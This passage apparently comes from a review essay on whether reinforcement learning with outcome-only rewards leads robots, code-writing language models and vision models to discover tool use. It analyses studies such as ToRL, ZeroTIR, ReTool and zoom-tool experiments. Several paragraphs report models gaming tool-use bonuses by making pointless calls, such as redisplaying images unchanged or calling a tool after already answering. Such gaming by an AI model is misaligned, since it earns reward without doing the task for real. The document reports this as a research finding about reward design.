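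Artificial evolution is another way to leave objects out of the reward. It produces many candidates and keeps those with the highest score, called fitness, rather than adjusting one policy. *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (2026) applies this to robot bodies. In one task, a robot mounted above a table has to repeatedly roll a cube over its edge, pulling it back each time so it doesn't travel too far. Fitness is the number of full turns in 60 seconds. It has no term for the table, although the robot has to press the cube against the table to turn it.

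However, the policy that controls each body learns from a shaped reward that penalizes lifting the cube, and an attempt ends early if the robot lifts it. The robots therefore have no alternative to using the table. Selection can favour bodies that use the table well, but it can't show whether bodies would have evolved to use it without these constraints. A version that counted only turns and allowed lifting would be a better test.

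### The cases compared

| Case and object | What earns reward | Can the agent succeed without the object? | Length of the task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Held: wall | Reaching the grasp; raising it above the table top | Not with this training method | 40 steps (20 seconds) | 100% in simulation, 78% on a real robot |
| Stooke and colleagues: slab | Being near the pyramid; goals in other tasks refer to objects directly | Unlikely, since no ramp leads up | About 10 seconds of a two-minute episode | Success in one described episode |
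| Hafner and colleagues: pickaxes | Each of 12 items, including the pickaxes | No, under the rules of the game | About 24,000 actions for a person | Diamonds in 0.4% of episodes at the end of training |
| Yin and colleagues: table, when attaching a leg | Moving the leg to its goal; keeping the gripper near it | Not known | Grasp, adjust the grip, insert, screw | 94% in simulation, 56% on a real robot |
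| *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch*: table | Turns of the cube for selection; a shaped reward for learning | No, because lifting ends the attempt | Repeated turns for 60 seconds | Using the table is compulsory |

The wall and the table in the leg task are the clearest examples of emergent use. Both tasks are short compared with Minecraft, and their rewards guide the agent towards the goal without specifying what to push against.

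### What takes the opponent's place

The floor of the bin blocks the grasp, so tilting the box is worthwhile from the start. A fixed obstacle can therefore make an object useful, as the seekers do in hide-and-seek.

The opponent is harder to replace as a source of experience. Competing agents keep putting each other in new situations, but a box in a bin stays where it is until the robot moves it, so the designers have to supply useful situations. Zhou and Held started the box beside the wall, Yin and colleagues started some attempts with the task nearly complete, and the Minecraft rewards divided a long task into shorter ones.

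A robot trained from varied starting positions also needs enough practice. When Yin and colleagues ran fewer simulations in parallel, which also reduced the batch size, the robot made progress from positions near the goal but failed to learn the whole leg task. Small batches had a similar effect in hide-and-seek, where agents did not learn ramp defence. Agents evidently need large amounts of varied experience even without competition.

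In XLand, a task generator chose training tasks to suit the agents' current ability, and another procedure encouraged the agents to change their environment. Early in training, agents with the full method earned at least some reward in 84% of test tasks, while agents without these two parts learned nothing useful. In a later experiment, removing the generator alone cut performance on the agents' weaker tasks by about 65%. These agents always had other players around them, so the presence of other players doesn't guarantee useful experience either.

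Unlike an opponent, a fixed obstacle never adapts, so after Zhou and Held's robot reached 100%, the simulated task gave it no incentive to find another use for the wall. XLand's generator comes closer to the escalation of hide-and-seek because its tasks became harder as the agents improved, but it could only use the kinds of terrain, objects and goals that its designers had provided.

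## Language models rewarded only for correct answers

A pretrained language model can already solve some mathematics problems, so researchers can reward it only for correct final answers. If they also give the model access to a code interpreter, they can observe whether it learns to compute with the interpreter without being explicitly rewarded for using it.

### How an interpreter becomes part of the environment

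A language model acts by writing text in small pieces called tokens. It can write a program but can't run one, so researchers add software that monitors the text and runs the code. *TORL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) describes a typical version. When the model writes code followed by a marker that opens an output block, the software pauses the model and runs the code in a separate sandbox. It then inserts the result into the text, or the last line of the error message if the program crashes, and the model continues from there.

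In one of their examples, the model has to evaluate x⁶ − 5x⁵ + 6x⁴ + x² + 0.3x + 2 at x = −2 by Horner's method, which means repeatedly multiplying by x and adding the next coefficient. The problem also asks for v₁, the value after the first such step. The attempt goes as follows:

1. The model describes its approach and writes a Python function.
2. The software runs the function and inserts an error message, because the program treated a single integer as a list.
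3. The model writes that it needs to store the values properly, and writes a second program.
4. The software runs this program and inserts v₁ = −7.
5. The model answers that the polynomial equals 325.4 and v₁ is −7.

Both numbers are right, so the attempt receives a reward of 1. A wrong answer would have received −1. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model ran any code, so using the interpreter is useful only if it helps the model get the right answer.

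The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has no critic. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Every token that the model wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, so training on the Horner attempt would reinforce the program that crashed as well as the one that worked. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

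Li and colleagues exclude the interpreter's output from the training loss, the quantity minimized during training. If they included it, a correct answer would make the model more likely to write that output itself. The model might then learn to make up a plausible output after a program instead of using the real one.

Masking the interpreter's output also has a statistical justification, because the training method assumes that the model chose each token according to its own probabilities. The model rarely writes a token to which it gives a probability of 1%, so training rarely pushes hard towards that token. But the interpreter may insert the same token every time, which would distort the update without masking. Li and colleagues report that masking made training much more stable. The masked output still influences what the model writes next.

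### A model specialized in mathematics

Li and colleagues applied their method, ToRL, to the base versions of Qwen2.5-Math, a family of mathematics models from Alibaba. Base versions have learned to continue text but have not been trained further to follow instructions. The researchers trained the models on 28,740 problems, selected from 75,149 competition problems with checkable answers. The software ran only one program per attempt by default, so the Horner example must come from a run with a higher limit.

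In the first 100 training steps, the share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80%. More of the programs ran without errors, and correct responses had a higher share of working programs than incorrect ones. The model also wrote a growing share of its code before giving its final answer. Code written after the answer can't improve it unless the model then revises it.

The version with 7 billion parameters scored 43.3% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. A model given the same kind of training without an interpreter scored about 14 points lower. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the model scored 26.7% with an interpreter.

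AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a difference of ten percentage points is three problems. The ToRL model solved 13, the model trained without an interpreter about 9, and Alibaba's model 8. If we treat the 30 problems as a random sample of similar problems, a score of 43.3% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The advantage over training without the tool is therefore plausible, but the estimate of its size is imprecise.

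Li and colleagues also give an average of 62.1% over five benchmarks, but the five scores they list average 56.1%. The ToRL model's lead over Alibaba's tool-using model is therefore 8.6 points, not the 14.7 they report. The ToRL model still scores higher on all five benchmarks.

Li and colleagues tried two changes with a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model. Allowing two programs per attempt raised average accuracy by about 2 points but lengthened each training step from 237 to 288 seconds. Deducting 0.5 from the reward when a response contained code that failed to run did not improve performance. They suspect that the penalty encouraged the model to write overly simple programs.

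The penalty could also discourage the model from writing programs at all. If half of its programs fail, using code lowers the reward by 0.25 points on average. On a scale from −1 to 1, this cancels out a gain of 12.5 percentage points in accuracy, so the model would lose reward by writing programs that help less than that. The penalized version also falls outside the strict definition of emergent tool use, because its reward refers to the tool.

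### A general-purpose model

*Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) argues that starting from a model that already has tool skills makes it harder to see how such skills develop. It introduces ZeroTIR, a method similar to ToRL, and applies it to the general-purpose Qwen2.5 base models without demonstrations of tool use. The software executes each Python block as soon as the model closes it, and the limit on the number of programs varies between runs.

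The trained 7-billion-parameter model used code in 89% of responses and averaged 52.3% on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. The study compares this with 39.1% for SimpleRL-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without a tool. The comparison isn't controlled, because Li and colleagues list SimpleRL-Zero among the models built on Qwen2.5-Math.

The average also gives each AIME problem far more weight than a MATH500 problem. The ZeroTIR model solved 15 problems on AIME 2024 and 8 on AIME 2025, compared with 10 and 2 for SimpleRL-Zero. These 11 extra problems account for about 12 of the 13 points separating the models' averages. Their MATH500 scores differed by only 3 points.

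The study's better comparison is between two 7-billion-parameter models trained on the same problems with PPO, the algorithm used for hide-and-seek. During training, one model could run up to 20 programs per attempt and the other could run none. The model trained with the tool averaged 31.0% over seven benchmarks, and the other averaged 22.7%. The second model was allowed up to four programs during testing but wrote only 0.14 per response on average. Most of the gain came from AIME 2024, where the model trained with the tool solved 15 problems and the other solved 4. Both solved 8 problems on AIME 2025, and their scores on MATH500 were nearly equal.

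Larger models seem to benefit less. A model with 32 billion parameters averaged 38.2% when it could run four programs in both training and testing, and 34.2% when it could run two. A similar model trained without the interpreter averaged 35.9%, although its training used a different algorithm and different problems. A stronger model may make fewer calculation errors for the interpreter to prevent.

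There is also some evidence that the trained models rely on the interpreter. The researchers trained models with limits of 2, 4 or 8 programs, then tested them with limits from 1 to 16. Scores rose with the test limit, though the gains were smaller beyond 8. Models trained with a higher limit gained the most from a high test limit, but could do slightly worse than the others when allowed only one program. They had evidently learned to solve problems in ways that depended on using the tool repeatedly.

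The share of responses with code first dipped and then increased substantially. The study suggests that early attempts to make several calls earned poor rewards because the code was bad. This fits the earlier calculation, in which training reduces tool use as long as too many programs fail. To confirm this, one would have to check whether attempts with code were less accurate than attempts without it during the dip.

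The recovery isn't guaranteed. A 1.5-billion-parameter model with a limit of two programs was writing only 0.07 programs per response by the end of training, and it scored no better than one without the tool. With a limit of four, the same kind of model wrote 2.2 programs per response, and its average score rose from 10.6% to 16.3%.

### How the interpreter entered training

By default, ToRL's reward depends only on the answer, with no bonus or penalty for using code. ZeroTIR also bases its reward on the outcome. These rewards rule out the first two of the four possible routes to tool use, but not the interface or the prior.

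ToRL prompts the model to "integrate natural language reasoning with programs". The model loses no reward if it ignores this instruction, but the instruction makes the first attempts at tool use much more likely, as the grab action did for the hiders.

The software also depends on the model's existing tendency to write the marker for an output block. It runs the code only after the model writes this marker, which the prompt doesn't mention, so a base model without the tendency would never receive an output. The Qwen2.5 models had seen a great deal of code in pretraining, where a program is often followed by its output. ToRL inserts the real output in place of the one the model would otherwise have made up.

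The starting rate of 40% shows that the prompt and prior together had a strong effect. The tool-choice calculation showed that, at this rate, the model had almost no exploration problem to solve.

ZeroTIR's starting point is less clear, because the paper gives neither the prompt's wording nor the initial share of responses with code. The project's run script, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *openrlhf_async_pipline* (2025), loads a prompt template called ZERO_TIR, so the prompt was probably written for this purpose. The model must have written some code before training, since a share can't dip below zero.

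Differences between existing models also show how much earlier training matters. *Agent RL Scaling Law* reports that, when given access to an interpreter, Alibaba's instruction-tuned mathematics model used code in 95% of responses, while the general-purpose version never used code.

By the definition used here, running code did not emerge from reinforcement learning in ToRL, because the model already wrote programs in a form the software could run. The large increase in code use did emerge, because the model was not rewarded for it. The same is probably true of ZeroTIR.

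### Starting with demonstrations

Some researchers teach the model to use the tool before they reward it for answers. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected written solutions to mathematics problems and automatically replaced the manual calculations with code and its output. They discarded solutions with the wrong format or answer, then trained the instruction-following model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate the rest. After this training, they began reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

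They tested the models 32 times on each AIME and averaged the results. This reduces the effect of luck on individual attempts, but there are still only 30 different problems.

| Training of the 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 26.7% | not reported |
| Demonstrations of tool use only | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without the tool | 40.0% | 36.7% |
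| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning with the tool | 67.0% | 49.3% |

The model without the tool also began with demonstrations, written as ordinary text, and trained for 1,080 steps instead of 400. The full method's advantage therefore doesn't come merely from more reinforcement learning or from seeing worked solutions.

During reinforcement learning, the share of responses with code rose to about 98%. Programs became nearly five times as long and appeared earlier in the response, while the responses shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000. Feng and colleagues also describe a program that failed because it called an undefined function. The model noticed the error and wrote a complete version. They consider this emergent because no one had written demonstrations to teach self-correction, but a model that has read a lot of code has probably read many corrections of similar errors.

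Feng and colleagues say their method lets a model discover the best ways of using tools "without human priors". This claim is too strong, because the demonstrations show the model when to replace a calculation with code. Their experiment is evidence that a reward for correct answers can greatly improve an existing skill, but it can't show that the reward would have produced the skill without the demonstrations.

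Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, studied the same combination on a smaller scale with a calculator. In the task, Countdown, the model uses arithmetic to combine three or four given numbers into a target. For example, 99, 11, 46 and 48 make 44 as (99 − 11) / (48 − 46). The model trained first on demonstrations, then with a reward for its final expression. In one of their runs, calculator use rose from less than one call per attempt to about one.

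An increase like this doesn't show that the calculator helped. To build the demonstrations, Xu and Wang added a confirming calculator call to solutions that were already correct. In their example of a successful attempt at the problem above, the model finds the answer by itself, then checks it with the calculator. If a model calls the calculator whenever it finds a promising expression, training it to find more such expressions will produce more calls, even if the checks change nothing.

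Their accuracy figures are also ambiguous. After the same amount of reinforcement learning, the model with a calculator solved 56.6% of problems on the first attempt and the model without one solved 50.6%. But the scores before reinforcement learning were 35.8% and 26.4%, so the advantage already existed and then shrank. Some of the initial advantage may come from the demonstrations, which corrected faulty reasoning.

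### Discovery or amplification?

These results could mean that reinforcement learning leads models to discover how to use an interpreter, or that it amplifies a habit they already had from pretraining, the prompt or demonstrations.

ToRL seems to have amplified the model's existing use of code. The rise from 40% to 80% multiplied the odds of using code by 6, whereas a rise from 0.1% to 80% would have multiplied them by about 4,000. The algorithm also can't reinforce a use of code that never appears in the model's own attempts.

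Xu and Wang offer a way to measure amplification by reporting pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Their best training method raised pass@1 from 35.8% to 66.0%, but pass@16 only from 73.7% to 76.6%. The model became much more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but solved few new ones. With another method, pass@16 fell to 70.8%. Xu and Wang connect this with a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning often improves a model's first attempt but not its success over many attempts.

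However, this measurement concerns a model that had already seen demonstrations of the calculator, so it doesn't show whether a model could discover one. The result also depends on how many attempts the original model gets. Suppose a solution requires three correct steps, and the original model gets each one right 5% of the time, so it finds the solution in one attempt out of 8,000. If practice on easier problems raised the rate for each step to 60%, the trained model would find it in about one attempt out of 5. With 16 attempts per problem, the trained model would seem to have a new ability. With 50,000, the original model would almost certainly find the solution too, so training would seem to have made an existing ability more common.

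Discovery and amplification can therefore be stages of the same process. A model that has learned to write short programs can learn to write longer ones. The growth in program length in ReTool and the dip and recovery in ZeroTIR suggest that the models learned to write useful programs, not just to write code as often as possible.

Comparing ZeroTIR with the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 gives further evidence for discovery. The instruction-tuned model never used the interpreter it was offered, so a strong general background in code evidently doesn't guarantee tool use. But the two models also differ in their training and perhaps in their prompts, so the comparison doesn't show that the reward alone led ZeroTIR to use the interpreter.

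A better test would use a tool that the model could not have seen in pretraining, such as a calculator with invented commands. The prompt would list the commands without asking the model to use them, and the reward would depend only on the answer. One copy of the model would get a working calculator, and another would get one that always returns a blank. If calculator use rose from near zero in the first copy but not in the second, the model would have learned to use the tool because it was useful. If use rose in both, something other than the tool's usefulness would have caused the increase.

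If use stayed near zero in both, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might be unable to learn to use an unfamiliar tool from this reward, or it might have tried the calculator too rarely. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by raising the number of attempts per problem until nearly every group included several valid calls. They could then make the model more familiar with the commands in stages, from a bare list to a few worked examples, and measure how strong its initial tendency to use the calculator must be before the reward can strengthen it.

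## Where correct-answer rewards fail to produce tool use

The models in ToRL and ZeroTIR learned to run more code even though their reward depended only on their answers. The same kind of reward often fails to produce tool use in models that work with images and in some small language models. In several experiments, the models called their tools less and less during training, yet got more answers right.

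### Taking a second look at an image

A vision-language model answering a question about an image normally encodes the image once and reasons from that, so it can miss a small detail in a large photograph. Suppose someone asks what is written on a label attached to a piece of fabric on the fourth shelf of a cabinet. With a crop-and-zoom tool, the model can write the coordinates of a rectangle around the label, and the software adds an enlarged crop of that area to the conversation as a new image. The model can then answer or zoom again.

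As with a code interpreter, the prompt describes the tool in a schema, but the model does not have to use the tool. Zooming also helps only if the model first locates roughly the right area, and a badly placed crop may leave out the label.

### Teaching the tool before the task

Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model from Alibaba, to use five operations: zooming, rotating, flipping, drawing a line and marking a point. When they rewarded only correct answers in the required format, the model stayed near an average of one tool call per question. They describe this as almost never using tools, which seems inconsistent with that average, but in their examples the model often guesses from the original image or zooms once without changing its answer.

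Their own method, ToolsRL, has two stages of 200 training steps each. The first stage rewards skill with the tools and leaves out the answer to the original question. For example, the researchers turn a document sideways and reward the model for turning it back. They score a zoom by comparing the model's rectangle with the known position of the object:

score = 2TP / (2TP + 0.1FP + FN)

TP is the area of the object inside the rectangle, FP is the area of background inside it, and FN is the area of the object left outside. Suppose the object covers 100 pixels and the model picks a rectangle of 1,000 pixels that contains all of it. The 900 pixels of background add only 90 to the denominator, so the score is 200 / (200 + 90), or 0.69. If background counted as heavily as missing parts of the object, the score would be only 0.18, and the model would get little reward for the loose crops it can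 make early in training.

The second stage rewards correct answers but not tool calls, yet the model kept making about three to five calls per question. This is close to the test proposed earlier, which was to teach the tool and then return to the original reward. On randomly rotated or flipped documents, the model scored 77.3, compared with 62.6 after training on the answer reward alone. Using tools evidently did increase the answer reward on these documents, but the model had not learned to use tools when trained on that reward from the start.

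On other tasks, the extra skill made little difference. On questions about tables, for example, the tool-trained model scored 70.2 and the other model scored 70.6. A model that can already read an upright table gains little from rotating or enlarging it.

A weakness of the comparison is that the first stage gave the model extra training and information, including the positions of objects, which may have made it better at finding things even without zooming. The tool calls in the second stage are also not emergent by the strict definition, because an earlier reward referred to the tools and the model was already inclined to use them when the second stage began.

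When Dong and colleagues gave both rewards at once, the score on rotated documents was 58.1, lower than with the answer reward alone. They report that models trained this way often fell back on reasoning in text. In the first stage, the model marked points 0.23 times per question when a drawn point earned credit only within 10 pixels of its target, and 0.64 times when near misses also earned credit.

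### Small models that give up on tools

In *MENTOR* (2025), Choi, Song and colleagues gave two language models the same tools, one model with 8 billion parameters and one with 235 billion. The smaller model called tools more often but succeeded less. It tended to call simple or redundant functions, and many of its calls failed to run.

The small model learned to avoid tools when it was rewarded only for its final answer. This follows from the gradient described earlier whenever attempts with a tool receive less reward than attempts without one.

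Training on answers alone still raised average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks, from 21.3% to 26.1% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 33.4% to 38.6% for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A model can raise the same reward by reasoning better in text, so tool use can fall even when reinforcement learning is working.

Choi and colleagues also tried rewarding the small model for reproducing the large model's sequence of calls. The small model kept using tools, but its running total of invalid calls grew steadily. A running total can't fall, so its growth is informative only when compared with the total under their own, looser reward, which they designed to keep the model calling tools while limiting invalid calls. The looser reward gives credit for correct answers, for using the same set of tools as the large model in any order, and for attempts in which every call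 runs. With it, the two averages were 28.6% and 40.9%, two to three points higher than when only answers were rewarded.

Model size can't be the whole explanation, because an even smaller ZeroTIR model learned to use its interpreter when it could run up to four programs.

### Separating the tool's effect from the model's

When a model scores higher after training with a tool, the tool may contribute little to the gain, because the same training also improves the model's unaided answers. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, separated these two effects by testing every saved version of each model with and without crop-and-zoom. They trained two models on 14,745 questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

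The gap between the two test scores depends on which answers change when the tool becomes available:

- **Call gain** is the share of all questions that the model gets wrong without the tool but right after calling it.
- **Call harm** is the share that it gets right without the tool but wrong after calling it.
- **Schema gain** and **schema harm** are the corresponding shares when the tool is available but the model doesn't call it.

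The gap equals the two gains minus the two harms. For example, suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without the tool. When given the tool, it calls it on 20 of the 40 questions it had failed and corrects 8 of them. It also calls the tool on questions it had answered correctly and gets 5 of them wrong. Another answer that had been correct becomes wrong without a call. The call gain is 8%, the call harm is 5%, and the score rises by only 2 points, to 62%.

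The call gain is the product of three factors: the share of questions the model fails without the tool (0.4 in this example), how often it calls the tool on those questions (0.5), and how often those calls lead to a correct answer (0.4). The call gain can therefore shrink as the model gets better at answering without the tool, because there are fewer failures for the tool to correct.

The next table gives averages over six benchmarks, most of which require finding fine detail in large images. The main difference between the models is that Alibaba had already trained Qwen3-VL to use crop-and-zoom, but not Qwen2.5-VL.

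| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL, before → after | Qwen3-VL, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 48.4% → 63.4% | 53.0% → 69.3% |
| Accuracy with the tool available | 41.9% → 65.4% | 61.2% → 74.2% |
| Gap, in rounded points | −6 → +2 | +8 → +5 |
| Unaided failures corrected, when it calls | 9.7% → 13.2% | 41.1% → 36.6% |
| Unaided successes spoiled, when it calls | 39.8% → 4.4% | 15.7% → 6.8% |

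Having the tool available hurt Qwen2.5-VL's performance before training and helped slightly afterward, mostly because the tool's presence stopped doing harm. Tool calls rarely corrected a failure, either before or after training. The tool helped Qwen3-VL throughout training, but less at the end, because the model's performance without the tool had improved more than its performance with it.

Ma and colleagues also calculate the tool's share of the total change over training as 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL. The calculation adds the sizes of the changes and ignores their direction. For Qwen3-VL, the 0.22 mainly reflects an advantage that shrank, so it does not mean the tool accounts for 22% of the improvement.

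Ma and colleagues conclude that the models learned to "safely coexist" with the tool rather than master it. A constant correction rate might hide growing skill, because the questions a model still fails become harder as it improves. They therefore followed the questions that each model had failed at the start. The correction rate on these rose substantially, but the model could by then answer some of them without the tool. They found little improvement on the questions it still could not answer unaided.

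They also examined 370 questions from three benchmarks that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong without the tool, both before and after training, and still got wrong with the tool available. The model had not called the tool on 271 of them. The researchers checked 100 of these and judged that it should have called the tool on 82. On the other 99 questions it did zoom in, but the crop was wrong in 52 cases, and in 37 more the crop contained the evidence but the model still answered incorrectly.

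#### Why an earlier habit matters

Ma and colleagues then compared training without the tool, training with the tool and a reward only for correct answers, and training that added a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool.

These choices strongly affected Qwen2.5-VL. After training without the tool, it almost stopped calling it in tests, so both call gain and call harm were close to zero. When trained with the tool and the plain answer reward, it kept some call gain while call harm fell. The bonus made it call the tool much more often, which raised both call gain and call harm. Qwen3-VL's curves were similar under all three kinds of training.

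Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen3-VL's earlier training with the tool. The starting scores suggest how that training could matter. Having the tool available initially lowered Qwen2.5-VL's expected reward by about 0.06, while a bonus of 0.1 on correct answers adds about 0.04 for a model that is right 42% of the time. A bonus of that size can strongly affect whether calling the tool is worthwhile. For Qwen3-VL, calling the tool was already worthwhile, and the bonus only added to the benefit.

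The harm from Qwen3-VL's tool calls fell even when the model trained without the tool, so practice with zooming is probably not the main reason. The model may instead have become better at reading images, which would make it harder to mislead with a bad crop.

### A tool that matters only during training

Close inspection helps on most of the benchmarks in that study. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) chose a task in which zooming helps only sometimes. The model must judge from a photograph how objects are arranged in space, such as which of two things a man is facing. They started with Mini-o3, a version of Qwen2.5-VL that other researchers had already trained to zoom repeatedly, and trained it further on 1,200 questions. Before this further training, it scored 54.5% on the test's 5,250 multiple-choice questions.

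| Further training | Accuracy | Attempts that use the tool, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers | 59.2% | 20% → 2% |
| The same, with the tool banned throughout | 58.1% | 0% → 0% |
| Bonus for correct answers that use the tool | 59.9% | 20% → 100% |
| Reward for correct answers, plus an entropy bonus | 62.9% | 20% → 3% |
| Entropy bonus, with the tool banned throughout | 57.8% | 0% → 0% |

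In Dong and colleagues' experiment, a model that had learned the tools kept using them under an answer reward. Mini-o3 could also zoom but lost the habit, which suggests that zooming rarely helped enough to justify a call on these photographs. Their objects vary widely in size, whereas visual search tests consist mostly of tiny targets. Each call also lengthens an attempt and gives the model another image to interpret.

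Tool use collapsed even though Kim and colleagues used a version of the training algorithm that reduces its bias toward short responses, which might otherwise have explained the decline. They also excluded attempts that ran too long instead of counting them as failures. Tool use fell to nearly zero on a separate set of 6,000 questions as well, where the model had initially used the zoom tool in about 40% of attempts.

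By the end of ordinary training, the model used the zoom tool in only about one attempt in fifty, so taking the tool away at that point could change few of its answers. Yet a model trained without the tool finished 1.1 points lower. Kim and colleagues propose that the tool acts as scaffolding: the model uses evidence in early crops to learn to judge the whole image, and can then do without the crops.

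The 1.1-point difference alone is weak support for this idea. Each condition has a single reported score, and two runs of the same method could easily differ by a point. The ban also blocked a behavior that Mini-o3 had learned earlier, and this disruption may have lowered accuracy somewhat.

The entropy results are more persuasive. Like the bonus in hide-and-seek, the entropy bonus encourages varied output, but it switches on only when the model's output becomes too predictable. It raised accuracy by 3.7 points when the model could zoom and lowered it by 0.3 when the model could not, so more varied text alone doesn't explain the gain. The model also looked at a wider range of places. The average overlap between its crops for the same question was 0.49, compared with about 0.55 for both ordinary training and training with the tool bonus. Using the entropy bonus for only the first 60 steps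 gave 62.5%, nearly the full benefit. The reported 62.9% is the highest score on the test questions at any point during training, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

The run with the tool bonus showed the opposite of scaffolding. The model zoomed in every attempt but was only 0.7 points more accurate than one that almost never zoomed. It kept cropping much the same areas, so the extra calls didn't give it more evidence. In another experiment, with medical images and a wider set of tools, the same three methods ranked in the same order, scoring 46.3% with the answer reward, 47.2% with the tool bonus and 48.8% with the entropy bonus.

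### The case for rewarding tool calls

In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) argue that a reward for correct answers gives too little guidance when a task requires several tools, each with its own settings. They instead compare the model's tool calls with known correct ones and give partial credit for the right tool, the right setting names and the right values.

Suppose the correct call asks a weather service for the temperature in Paris in Celsius, and the model asks for Paris in Fahrenheit. It earns one point for the tool, one for the setting names and one for the city, out of a possible four. Their formula converts this to a scale from −3 to 3:

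6 × 3/4 − 3 = 1.5

An all-or-nothing reward would give this call the same score as nonsense. Partial credit lets the model learn which attempts were nearly right. Qian and colleagues report a 17% improvement over the original models and 15% over models trained to imitate examples.

This reward is easy to defend when the correct call is most of what the user wants, as in booking a table, but harder to defend when the tool is only a means to an answer, because there may be several good ways to reach it, including using no tool.

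A different argument for a tool reward is that models may abandon tools before learning what the tools can do. In *ToolVision*, Mao, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave a vision-language model specialised programs for reading text, finding objects, estimating depth and counting. When they rewarded only outcomes, the number of tool calls fell to zero while the total reward kept rising. They point out that every call is risky because the model's code may fail or the program may misread the image.

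Such tools can supply abilities that the model lacks. On photographs of many similar objects, the original model's count was off by 44.7 on average. The error fell to 15.8 after training on demonstrations of tool use, and to 11.6 after reinforcement learning with a selective tool reward. The finished model used the counting tool on all of these questions. However, the comparison of scores across training stages omits the run rewarded only for outcomes, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the model lost when it stopped using tools in that run.

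### The case against, and a selective reward

A simple bonus rewards tool calls whether or not they help. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly without a tool and only 70% with it. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, plus a bonus of 0.2 if the model used the tool. The expected reward is then 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 with the tool and 0.80 without it, so training would push the model to use the tool more even though it would make more mistakes.

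Mao and colleagues tried a bonus of exactly this size on every question. The model learned to redisplay images unchanged and to rotate or flip them for no reason. On a benchmark of small details in large photographs, it scored 77.0%, the same as before reinforcement learning. A model trained with their selective reward scored 85.9% and also beat the model given the bonus on every question on all eight other benchmarks.

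When Dong and colleagues rewarded any tool use that accompanied a correct answer, the model often used a cruder trick, writing its answer first and calling a tool afterwards. In Kim and colleagues' study, the bonus slightly raised accuracy on the main test but lowered it on a separate test of depth perception. The model scored 74.5% on that test after training with the bonus, compared with 76.7% after ordinary training and 77.6% before either kind of training.

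To avoid needless calls, Mao and colleagues measure in advance which questions need a tool. The model first makes 16 attempts at each question without tools. If at most 8 are correct, it makes 8 more with tools available but optional. A question counts as strongly needing tools if at least two of these 8 attempts succeed with a tool and at most one succeeds without. A correct answer to such a question earns a bonus of 0.5 if it uses a tool and no call fails. If exactly one attempt succeeds with a tool, the bonus is 0.2. Easier questions have no bonus, and each call beyond the sixth lowers the reward by 0.05 on any question.

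The procedure can still classify a question as needing a tool when the model only calls one out of habit. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time and always calls a tool that doesn't help. In 96% of cases, at least two of its 8 attempts would be correct, and none of those would be without a tool, so the question would count as strongly needing one. Mao and colleagues reply that nothing rewards tool calls at this point, so a model that can answer directly will do so. But the model has just learned from demonstrations full of tool calls, and Ma and colleagues found that models call tools on questions they can answer unaided. Comparing success rates with and without tools on each question would be safer.

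Tool use counts as emergent only if the reward leaves tools out. Among these remedies, only Kim and colleagues' entropy bonus meets that requirement, and their model ended up hardly using tools.

### Conditions and results

Tool use held up best where a model had both some skill with a tool and a task that called for it. Neither was enough by itself. Mini-o3 had the skill but little need, while Dong and colleagues' untrained model needed to read sideways documents but had little skill. The table covers only training phases that gave no reward for tool calls. Its entries for need are judgements based on the tasks, because few of the researchers measured need directly.

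| Case | Prior skill | Early success with the tool | Need for the tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToRL: code interpreter | Strong habit of writing code | Many programs run, and more do so with training | High for competition mathematics | Code use rises from 40% to 80% of responses |
| Dong and colleagues, answers only | No special training | Low for marking points; otherwise not reported | High for rotated documents, low for tables | About one call per question |
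| Dong and colleagues, after the tool stage | Trained on each operation | Raised by the first stage | The same | Three to five calls; large gain on rotated documents |
| Choi and colleagues, small language model | Calls often, but poorly | Many calls fail | Moderate, since accuracy also rises without tools | The model comes to avoid tools |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL | None with this tool | Calls correct 10% of failures and spoil 40% of successes | High for small details | Much less harm, little more correction |
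| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-VL | Already trained on this tool | Calls correct 41% of failures and spoil 16% of successes | High at first, then lower as the model improves | The tool still helps, but by less |
| Kim and colleagues, answers only | Already trained to zoom | Not reported | Low to moderate | Use falls from 20% to 2%; accuracy rises |
| Mao and colleagues, outcomes only | Some, from demonstrations | Calls are error-prone; rate not reported | High for counting, mixed elsewhere | Calls fall to zero; reward rises |

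## Observations of pretrained agents and released models

A pretrained agent can use an object in a new game without further training because it already has some idea of what the object is for. *AgentGarten*, a paper from MirroS and three Chinese universities, describes hide-and-seek agents that built shelters and climbed ramps after a few dozen games, whereas OpenAI's agents had needed tens of millions.

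### Hide-and-seek with a pretrained model

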